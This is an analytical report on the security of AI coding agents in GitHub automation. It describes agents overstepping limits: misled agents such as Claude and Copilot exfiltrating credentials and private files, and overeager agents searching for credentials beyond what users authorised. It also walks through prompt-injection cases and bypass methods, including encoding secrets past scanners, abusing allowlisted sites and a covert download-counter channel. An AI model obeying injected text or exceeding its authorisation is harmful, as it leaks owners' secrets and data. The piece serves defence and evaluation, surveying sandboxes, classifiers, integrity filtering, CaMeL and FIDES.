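Programs outside the sandbox can undo the protection it provides. *The July 2026 Coding Agent Exploit Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that four research teams published working attacks on coding agents within about ten days, affecting Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The attacks relied on trusted programs outside the sandbox that act on files the agent has written, and none attacked a sandbox directly.

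### Outgoing traffic and stored credentials

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with a phishing email. It looked like a colleague's request and came with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. An employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

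This shows what happens once the model attributes an attacker's text to its operator, a mistake that Cline's workflow made more likely. It doesn't estimate how often an attack through a stranger's issue would succeed, because the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

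Traffic limits usually take the form of a list of approved destinations, and Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker can use an approved destination to steal data. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy that checks outgoing traffic allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on the list.

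Anthropic had treated the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations and now describes each entry as a "capability grant". Approving an address gives the agent, and anyone who can mislead it, access to every function there. For Cowork, this included uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic added a proxy that passes a request only if it carries the session's own token. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

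The lesson applies to repository agents. A triage agent has to reach GitHub to label an issue, but GitHub also accepts public comments and new public files. A rule that limits only which sites the agent can reach can't allow the label and block the comments and files, so someone has to restrict what the agent's token can do on GitHub.

The most robust of these measures is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited session token that Anthropic can revoke separately. A misled agent can still misuse the access that token allows, but it can't hand over the user's main credentials.

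Anthropic also found that the virtual machine software and widely used isolation tools it had adopted held up in all three of its agent products. The files got out through a proxy that Anthropic had written itself.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic built auto mode as a third option because permission prompts tire users and sandboxes need configuring for each new task. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks some of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Reading, searching and anything the user's narrower standing rules permit run without a check. Changes to files inside the project also run without a check, because the developer can review them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

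The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about that action at more length. A separate scanner examines tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if there is no user.

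In an automated job on GitHub, the workflow's prompt takes the place of the user's messages. If the workflow pastes a stranger's text into that prompt, as Cline's did, the classifier would presumably treat the stranger's request as evidence of what the maintainer wants.

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager. The May article's statement that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from those 52 cases, of which it missed about nine. An overeager agent exceeds what the user authorised without any attacker involved, for example by searching for other credentials when its own stop working. The 83% therefore isn't a detection rate for prompt injection.

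In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Tests since auto mode became the default

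Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans on August 14, 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but non-interactive runs still started in manual mode. A GitHub job therefore uses auto mode's classifier only if someone turns auto mode on.

In its announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with human review and reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never received.

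Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and the results for OpenAI's agent suggest that a reviewing model can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex ran without restrictions and in 5.83% with its automatic reviewer. The Claude results are weaker evidence. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode or any other safeguard, so auto mode's classifier had very few successful attacks to prevent. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them against the newer ones.

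Attackers who aimed at auto mode itself did much better. In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a method that got Claude Opus 5 to run hostile code in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one set-up and four of five in another. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the session began with a request to summarise a web page and that Anthropic considers the behaviour to be working as designed.

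The classifier had approved a command that looked harmless but loaded one of the attacker's files. In a few runs, Claude then detected the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison (2026) first reported the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't the classic kind because the model never followed an instruction from the page. That makes the result more troubling for a classifier, which must predict what a command will do without receiving the contents of the folder it runs in.

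A second researcher, veganmosfet, tested a repository that contained only a picture. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* reports that Claude ran untrusted code with the classifier's approval in six of ten trials, but calls the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode the hardest target so far. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in an earlier test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests with no attacker. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never went to the classifier.

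The samples are small, and the researchers built their attacks to succeed, so the 60% figure doesn't show what an average user faces. But a stranger who targets a repository can do the same. Auto mode looks clearly better than a tired human, but a poor choice as the only barrier. Anthropic's May article similarly describes it as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Rehberger and Willison would run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

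### Three rounds with Claude Code's GitHub action

All of this assumes that the tooling enforces the limits it appears to enforce. Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, tested that assumption on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so customer carelessness could not explain the results.

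According to Arent's detailed write-up of the talk, Anthropic's GitHub action has a mode that starts when somebody mentions Claude in an issue. Anthropic had chosen which tools Claude could use there without asking permission, including file editing and a few git commands. A validator ran 23 checks on each command, mostly for characters and patterns used to hide one command inside another.

The validator accepted any git command without such patterns as harmless. But git has an option that names another program to run, and the validator treated that name as ordinary text. An attacker whose issue got Claude to use the option could run code on the runner and take every secret in the workflow. Anthropic fixed this by removing most shell commands from the defaults, including the git command that Meged had used.

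Meged then found a flaw in Claude Code itself, which kept a list of more than 40 read-only commands that it approved automatically. A second list named the reading commands that had to stay within the project's folder. The permission check relied on the second list covering every command on the first that could open a file, but some were missing. With one of the missing commands, Claude could read any file on the runner, including one in which the operating system exposes a program's secrets.

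Meged got the secrets out through an option in the action that copied the results of Claude's tools into the job's summary page. Whoever enabled that option was assuming the results would contain nothing confidential. Anthropic closed this route but did not change the file reading, because it had never meant the read-only list as a security barrier.

Meged could therefore still read the secrets and needed only another way to send them. Claude Code's web tool fetched pages from about 98 approved sites without asking, so that agents could look up documentation. The tool's design assumed that fetching a page from a reputable site gives nothing away. One approved site was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and a public counter records each download. An attacker could make Claude's choice of pages depend on the secret, then read the secret from the counters.

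MITRE, which maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, lists this one as CVE-2026-54316. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) rates it 6.0 out of 10 and lists it as fixed in version 2.1.163. The approval had covered the whole site, including pages that attackers controlled, and it overrode the deployer's list of allowed tools, so even a maintainer who had carefully restricted the agent was exposed. The mistake was to approve a destination without considering everything a request to it can do. Anthropic had described the same mistake in May, after the leak from Cowork.

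Another researcher found a flaw in an earlier step of the same action, the check on who may start the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the check admitted any account whose name marked it as a bot, on the assumption that administrators had installed the bot, although anyone can register such an account.

### Google's Gemini CLI

Google used its own GitHub action to run Gemini CLI on every new issue in the program's repository. The action approved all tool calls automatically. Meged got past both of the precautions Google had taken.

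The first was to keep secrets away from the agent. Gemini CLI ran as two processes, a parent that held the secrets and a child that received a copy of the parent's settings with the secrets removed. Google assumed the child had no other way to get them, but the operating system let one process inspect another's settings, so a command in the child could read the originals from the parent.

The other precaution was an allowlist of a few harmless commands, which should have blocked the command that did the reading. But the workflow ran in automatic-approval mode. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, which reproduces Google's advisory, explains that the program ignored the detailed part of the list in this mode, so permission to run one harmless shell command became permission to run any.

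The advisory also covers the assumption that it is safe to load settings from a project's folder when no user is present. A contributor's pull request could include a settings file that ran code on the machine before the sandbox started. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) records this flaw as CVE-2026-12537, with the maximum severity of 10.

Google's fix, in version 0.39.1, enforces the allowlist even in automatic-approval mode and loads a folder's settings only if the deployer has declared the folder trusted. The advisory doesn't mention any change to the parent and child processes, so the first route seems to be closed only as long as the allowlist can't be bypassed. The advisory also warns that the new rules may make existing workflows fail, some silently, and leaves deployers to decide whether their inputs are trustworthy.

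### Ordinary bugs or inherited assumptions

Defenders of the tooling can answer that these are ordinary software bugs. MITRE classifies them under old headings such as improper input validation and overly permissive lists. The vendors could reproduce each flaw, correct it and write a test to prevent its return, which nobody can do for a model's tendency to accept well-written falsehoods. Outsiders also find such bugs, and Google's advisory and MITRE's record each credit a researcher besides Meged. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that the vendors have patched everything Meged found, including a flaw in a Codex workflow that let one agent write instructions for a more privileged one.

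Meged replies that people who deploy an agent "inherit every assumption that the developer made" for them. In all three products, one component labelled something safe, and another acted on the label with more power than the label justified. Deployers usually can't find these decisions because they are in the program's code, not in the workflow file. Meged advises reading the defaults instead of the documentation.

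Zhu and colleagues provide independent support. They looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in each of 40 coding agents and confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 combinations. Users had to turn it on in 109 of those. The team couldn't establish whether the mechanism existed, or whether it was on by default, in another 112 combinations. Among closed-source products this was true of more than half. A maintainer choosing an agent is unlikely to learn more than a research team that examined the code and manuals.

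Patches also take time to reach downstream users. Red Hat includes Claude Code in OpenShift Dev Spaces, and its notice on the web tool flaw, *CVE-2026-54316*, lists a vulnerable version with the fix deferred. Google's action fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most of its users would have received the fix automatically, but a project that had pinned a specific version has to update it by hand. Pinning is otherwise good practice, because it protects against malicious releases such as the one that went out under Cline's name.

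The reply about ordinary bugs is right for each flaw individually. It is weaker for the series, because Anthropic patched Claude Code three times in about three months and Meged found another way through after each of the first two patches. The more important problem is that a corrected list still depends on someone having foreseen everything each command or website can do, whereas an agent without a shell has no commands to misjudge. All of Meged's successful attacks on Claude Code got past lists and text checks that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic's own review of its products found weakness in the same kind of component. The case for enforcement in the tooling is therefore strongest for sandboxes built from mature components and for withholding tools from the agent entirely.

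The case for enforcement in the tooling is also stronger on a desktop, where Cowork can keep the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, than it has been on GitHub. Meged's attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI succeeded because the workflow's secrets were on the same runner as the agent. The vendors' tooling had to hide those secrets from the agent, and it failed in both products.

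## The case for enforcement in the platform

Supporters of platform enforcement would limit what an agent's job receives. GitHub issues the job's token, so it can make that token read-only. It also records which account wrote each comment, and a stranger can't change that record by writing like a maintainer. No comment, label or merge takes effect until GitHub's servers carry it out. Rules enforced at these points apply to any model and any agent program.

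The fullest attempt to build such rules is GitHub Agentic Workflows. A maintainer describes a task in plain English in a text file, with a block of settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. The agent can be Claude, Codex, Antigravity or GitHub's Copilot. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the research group GitHub Next developed the tool with Microsoft Research, and that GitHub opened it to all users on October 28, 2026 and has published no adoption figures since. A project that runs a vendor's action directly, as Cline did, doesn't get the tool's protections.

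Parts of the system, such as the sandbox and the firewall on the runner, resemble a vendor's tooling. But GitHub can combine them with the permissions of each job's token and the record of who wrote what, neither of which any agent vendor controls.

### An agent that may already be compromised

By default, no trust boundary separates the programs in a GitHub Actions job, so any of them can read the job's credentials and contact any address. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that this is convenient for ordinary automation but lets a misled agent do a great deal of damage. GitHub's designers therefore assume that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

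GitHub's *Security Architecture* goes further and assumes that an attacker may run any code inside the agent's container, a sealed-off environment on the runner. The controls outside the container are supposed to work even then, so they don't depend on the model resisting attacks. The threat model excludes hardware flaws, broken cryptography and covert channels, which send information through something not meant for communication. The download counters in Meged's last attack on Claude Code were arguably a covert channel.

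GitHub arranges the controls in three layers. The lowest layer, the substrate, consists of the runner's virtual machine, the software that separates containers, and three trusted containers that control the agent's connections. The substrate keeps the components apart unless that software has a flaw.

The configuration layer determines which components run, how they connect and which token each receives. The compiler checks these settings before the workflow can run. In strict mode, the default, it blocks write permission for the agent's job and wildcard approval of web addresses.

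The planning layer divides the run into stages and specifies what each stage may do and what it may pass on. This limits the damage from a compromised stage, but GitHub acknowledges that it can't make up for a token with too much access.

### Credentials outside the agent's container

An agent has to call its model, use its tools and reach some websites, and the first two usually require credentials. GitHub gives the credentials to the three trusted containers and routes the agent's requests through them.

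Calls to the model pass through a proxy that holds the key to the model service. Tool calls pass through a gateway, which starts each tool server in its own container and holds the credentials those servers need. The GitHub server offers the agent only read-only tools. All other web traffic passes through a firewall with a list of approved domains. Meged's route to the secrets in Gemini CLI would fail here unless the attacker first broke the isolation between containers.

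The separation isn't complete, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other programs that are already on the runner. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. Somebody has to choose which folders to hide, so this method could fail in the same way as the vendors' lists of commands.

A proxy also protects a key from theft, but an attacker may still be able to use the key through the proxy. *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to identify its callers, since any code in the agent's container can send it requests. An attacker could therefore make the agent do unpaid work, the kind of abuse that Software Mansion described. A spending limit reduces the potential loss, and Rojas gives the default as $10 per run.

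### Safe outputs

An agent without secrets can still flood a project with pointless issues or post harmful links. In Agentic Workflows, the agent can't post anything itself because its job has only read permission. To add a comment or label or open a pull request, it submits a request to a component called safe outputs, which stores the request in a file, so the change doesn't happen while the agent is running.

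Once the agent has stopped, ordinary code processes the stored requests. It drops requests for types of change the maintainer hasn't allowed and enforces limits, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes links to sites outside the approved list, which closes one route for leaking data, and masks any workflow secrets that appear verbatim in the text. A separate job then makes the remaining changes, using a token with only the permissions they need. For example, the job that posts comments can write to issues but can't change code.

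These deterministic rules check the type, number and format of the changes but not whether a comment is true, so judgement manipulation gets past safe outputs just as it gets past a sandbox.

GitHub's one check that might catch it is a threat-detection job, which examines the stored requests, any proposed code and the workflow's prompt before the writing job starts. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this job uses a language model, by default the same one as the workflow. The model gives a separate yes or no for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. In the configuration described there, a single yes or a failure of the detection job stops the run before anything reaches the repository. According to GitHub's current overview, maintainers can choose between blocking and review.

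The detector has no write permission and no access to the agent's running environment, so an attacker who deceives it gains only a wrong verdict. But deceiving it may not be much harder than deceiving the agent, because the two normally share a model and the requests may contain text the attacker has shaped. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier to avoid this kind of persuasion. Maintainers can assign the check to another model, add conventional scanners for credentials or known code flaws, or turn the step off. *Threat Detection* does not report how many attacks the detector catches.

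### Filtering by author

Safe outputs restricts what the agent can send, and integrity filtering restricts what it receives. When the agent requests issues, comments or pull requests from GitHub, the gateway determines each item's integrity level and removes those below the workflow's minimum. The model never processes the removed items, so their wording can't influence it.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why the filter judges content by provenance rather than wording. Provenance means the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has since endorsed the item. When a filter relies on wording, attackers learn to rephrase a blocked instruction or spread it over several fields, and maintainers have to keep deciding how much legitimate text they are willing to lose. The integrity filter is built on decentralized information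 flow control, a formal model in which labels on data determine where the data may go.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and everything on the default branch, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators, pull requests that don't come from a fork, trusted bots, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Items by contributors, including first-time contributors |
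| None | Items by everyone else, including accounts with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items by accounts the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow with the minimum set to "approved" receives only approved and merged items. GitHub applies this minimum by default in public repositories and applies no minimum in private ones. It recommends "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, and "unapproved" for triage. The default would hide most strangers' bug reports from a triage agent, so a project that wants to answer outsiders quickly has to lower it. GitHub suggests "none" for tasks such as detecting spam, as long as somebody reviews the results before they take effect.

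Maintainers can also change the level of a single item. They can name trusted users, whose posts then count as approved, or choose a label that promotes any issue carrying it. Another label can demote an item to "none", which overrides both kinds of promotion. Nothing overrides a block. An optional feature also lets owners, members and collaborators promote an item with a thumbs-up or heart emoji, or demote it with a thumbs-down or confused face.

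Promotion relies on the maintainer having read what the agent will read. A maintainer who gives an innocent-looking issue a thumbs-up would presumably promote any hidden HTML comment along with it. The level also applies to the whole post, so if a collaborator pastes a stranger's error log into a comment, the log counts as approved.

A workflow can also insert the text of the issue that triggered it directly into the agent's prompt, without a request to GitHub. *Security Architecture* describes a separate cleaning step for this text. The step removes control characters, shortens long passages, deletes links to unapproved sites and turns HTML tags into plain text in parentheses, but it doesn't rank authors. An earlier step can check the role of whoever triggered the workflow.

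GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write approved comments, since all trust comes from the maintainers. It also acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks from one repository to another, because it sorts text by trustworthiness, not secrecy. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that data returned by the approved tools "can still manipulate AI behavior".

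### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that used GitHub both to send instructions to an agent and to retrieve the credentials it stole. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's post. The name plays on "command and control", the servers from which attackers direct hijacked computers, though Guan's attack needed no such server. The instructions arrived in pull request titles, issues and comments, and the credentials went out in comments and commits. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan showed that the attack worked against agents from three companies.

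Anthropic's security review action inserted the pull request's title into Claude's prompt and ran Claude with all of the job's credentials and no restriction on tools. Claude followed instructions in the title and published the credentials as a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used in the attack, but Guan points out that another command gives the same result. Google's Gemini action published its own API key in a comment on an issue.

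By default, GitHub already withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, so an outsider's attack on the review action works only where a project has chosen to supply them, for example through `pull_request_target`.

The attack on Copilot's coding agent is a harder case for the platform view, because GitHub makes both the agent and the platform it runs on. A stranger's issue contained a visible, harmless request and a hidden comment with further instructions. A maintainer who saw only the request assigned the issue to Copilot. GitHub had added three protections to the agent beyond the model's own resistance, and Guan got past all of them.

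GitHub had removed credentials from the settings of Copilot's shell, but the shell could still read them from the settings of other processes on the same machine. A scanner checked Copilot's changes for credentials before they left the machine, but it looked for the characters that GitHub's tokens begin with, and the attack had Copilot encode the text first. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub, which Copilot needs to deliver its work. Copilot placed four credentials in a pull request, where the attacker could download and decode them.

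GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue without significant risk. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had meant to prevent the exposure. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called it a "previously identified architectural limitation" that GitHub was looking for ways to restrict.

Owning the platform didn't make GitHub's agent safe, but the three protections were the kind that had failed in the vendors' tooling, and the first repeated Google's mistake with Gemini CLI. None of them used the controls that only the platform has. GitHub didn't filter the issue by its author, and it let the agent that had read the issue write directly to the repository. Agentic Workflows changes both, and its containers are meant to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

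Keeping credentials away from the agent is especially important because GitHub's searches for leaked credentials are easy to evade. The masking step in Agentic Workflows looks for exact copies of a secret, so it would presumably miss an encoded one. Guan also found stolen credentials in the workflow's log, which few maintainers read. In November 2026 GitHub (2026) began publicly previewing a scanner for these logs. The scanner searches for known patterns after a run has finished, and by then an attacker watching the log may already have copied the credentials.

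### GitLost

In July 2026, while Agentic Workflows was in public preview, the security company Noma showed that an agent built with it could leak private files. Levi's *GitLost* describes the workflow that Noma attacked. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

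Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. Levi writes that GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but that after repeated attempts, adding one word got the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing. The guardrail Levi describes therefore depended on the model's tendency to refuse.

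The workflow's owner must have given the agent, which answered public issues, access to private repositories. A job's normal token covers only the repository where the job runs, and GitHub explains that an agentic workflow can read others only with a personal access token that someone has created and configured for it. Integrity filtering didn't narrow this access, because the filter covers every repository the token can read unless the maintainer lists particular ones.

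Most of the deterministic controls seem to have worked as designed. The agent changed no code, its only output was a permitted comment, and Levi reports no stolen credentials. The output rules search for credentials and unapproved links, and a private README may contain neither. Threat detection was presumably on, since GitHub enables it along with safe outputs, but its leak check also looks for passwords, keys and tokens, not for private documents posted in public comments.

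The role of integrity filtering is less clear. Levi's list of settings mentions no minimum level. The default for public repositories should have removed a stranger's issue from the results of the agent's requests, but it wouldn't have helped if the workflow had inserted the issue into the prompt. The published run also took place in a repository under Noma's account. If a member or collaborator opened the issue, the filter would have rated it as approved. The demonstration therefore doesn't establish that an outsider would have got past the default, although Levi writes that an attacker needs no access or credentials.

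The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub hadn't yet documented it. Treating it as a configuration error has some merit, because the owner could have prevented the leak by leaving out the wider token, restricting it to public repositories or withholding the power to comment.

But the configuration wasn't unusual. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, it quoted a customer who praised the system for changes that span several repositories. The compiler rejects other dangerous settings, but it accepted this combination. GitHub had the information it needed to stop the leak, since it knows which repositories are private and where each comment will appear. The owner's token made the leak possible, but the design had no rule against posting private text in public, which a platform is well placed to enforce.

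GitHub Next had described the missing rule in its post on integrity filtering. The system already attached secrecy labels to data from private repositories and tracked where the data went, but it didn't yet block transfers to the wrong place. GitHub doesn't appear to have announced that it now enforces these labels. It claims in its current overview that six layers "prevent agents from leaking private data": validation, the sandbox, credential isolation, integrity filtering, threat detection and safe outputs. None of these layers checks whether the text in a comment is too secret for the people who can read it.

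The October release may have narrowed the gap in another way. Rojas, relying on other coverage, reports that it added enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. Even without enforcement of labels, such an enclave could keep private data away from an agent that posts in public. Until GitHub documents such a barrier, it is safer to use separate workflows for reading private repositories and for answering strangers, and to pass nothing from the first to the second.

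Maintainers can also switch off or bypass much of the system. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, and GitHub says custom steps need a separate review. A maintainer who feeds the agent's output into a custom job with a publishing token could reopen a path from a stranger's issue to a public release.

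## What separating instructions from data would require

Integrity filtering keeps a stranger's text away from the agent, so it helps least when the agent's job is to read that text. Web developers had a similar problem with SQL injection, because a website has to accept text from its visitors, such as names and addresses. They solved it with the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with gaps in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database parses the command before filling the gaps, so if a surname contains a command, the database stores it as text instead of running it.

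### Why a model has no parameterised query

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that parameterised queries work because a database already processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model takes in both as one sequence of tokens. Training the model and marking the data are only attempts to add that distinction afterwards.

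David C prefers the comparison with a confused deputy. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a triage agent reading a stranger's issue could post a comment, as the stranger can, but couldn't read the project's credentials.

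ASIDE and similar designs help a model distinguish instructions from data by representing their tokens differently inside the network. This makes the model more likely to keep the two separate but doesn't guarantee it. A bigger obstacle is that, while a database never has to interpret a surname, an agent fixing a bug has to understand the bug report and carry out some of the requests in it.

### Two models and a controller

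The nearest equivalents to a parameterised query separate instructions from data outside the model. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes material between them and stores untrusted text under variable names.

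Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, using the variable name as a placeholder for text it never sees. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches a model that can act on it.

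Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model, whereas a free-text answer could carry another injection. He called the whole proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would defeat it.

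Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a further weakness in the pattern, which protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document there.

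### A plan written as code

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this, and it also tracks where each value came from. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the system opens any untrusted data, so nothing in the data can change the program.

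A special interpreter then runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. For example, a program might fetch an email, have a quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send Bob a reminder. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it came from an email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy for sending email might accept only recipients the user already trusts, and the system can ask the user about anyone else.

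Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. But somebody still has to write and maintain its policies, and users may tire of its approval requests, as they did of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Later projects tested CaMeL with its policies enforced, mostly on AgentDojo, whose simulated environments cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. In *Kairos* (2026), average attack success fell from 28.3% for an undefended agent to 0.4%, but task completion without attacks fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 18 of 48 in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which attributes the low score to strict policies. That explanation is plausible, because a different system with comparable policies completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its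 policies off and 8 with them on, close to the 7 that CaMeL completed with its policies on.

CaMeL's tool outputs also have to be specified in advance, because the privileged model writes the code to process them before they exist. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add full descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable performance. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a calendar tool, but a coding agent also has to read compiler errors and test logs, whose contents are much harder to specify beforehand.

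### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. If a model's input includes anything untrusted, FIDES marks the output as untrusted too, because it can't tell which parts of the input shaped the output. Similarly, only people allowed to read all of the input may read the output. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text based on both.

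A single untrusted email would make the planning model's whole context untrusted, so FIDES hides untrusted content in variables. The planner can have a quarantined model process a variable, or it can open the variable itself, but then its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer use some tools. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if it decided to do so in a trusted context, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

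FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy can therefore let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while blocking untrusted free text from influencing it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attack in its environment. With no policies enforced, a basic agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21. With the same policies enforced on both, neither carried out any, so the benefit of FIDES was that it completed more of the work overall.

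| Share of tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A more capable model helps because it is better at handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But the policy blocks some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A coding agent has much the same task when a maintainer assigns it to an issue.

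No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of a text, because those break no policy. Judgement manipulation would often fall into that category. The formal guarantee covers direct transfers of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. Meged's download-counter attack leaked a secret in a similar way.

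### Successors in 2026

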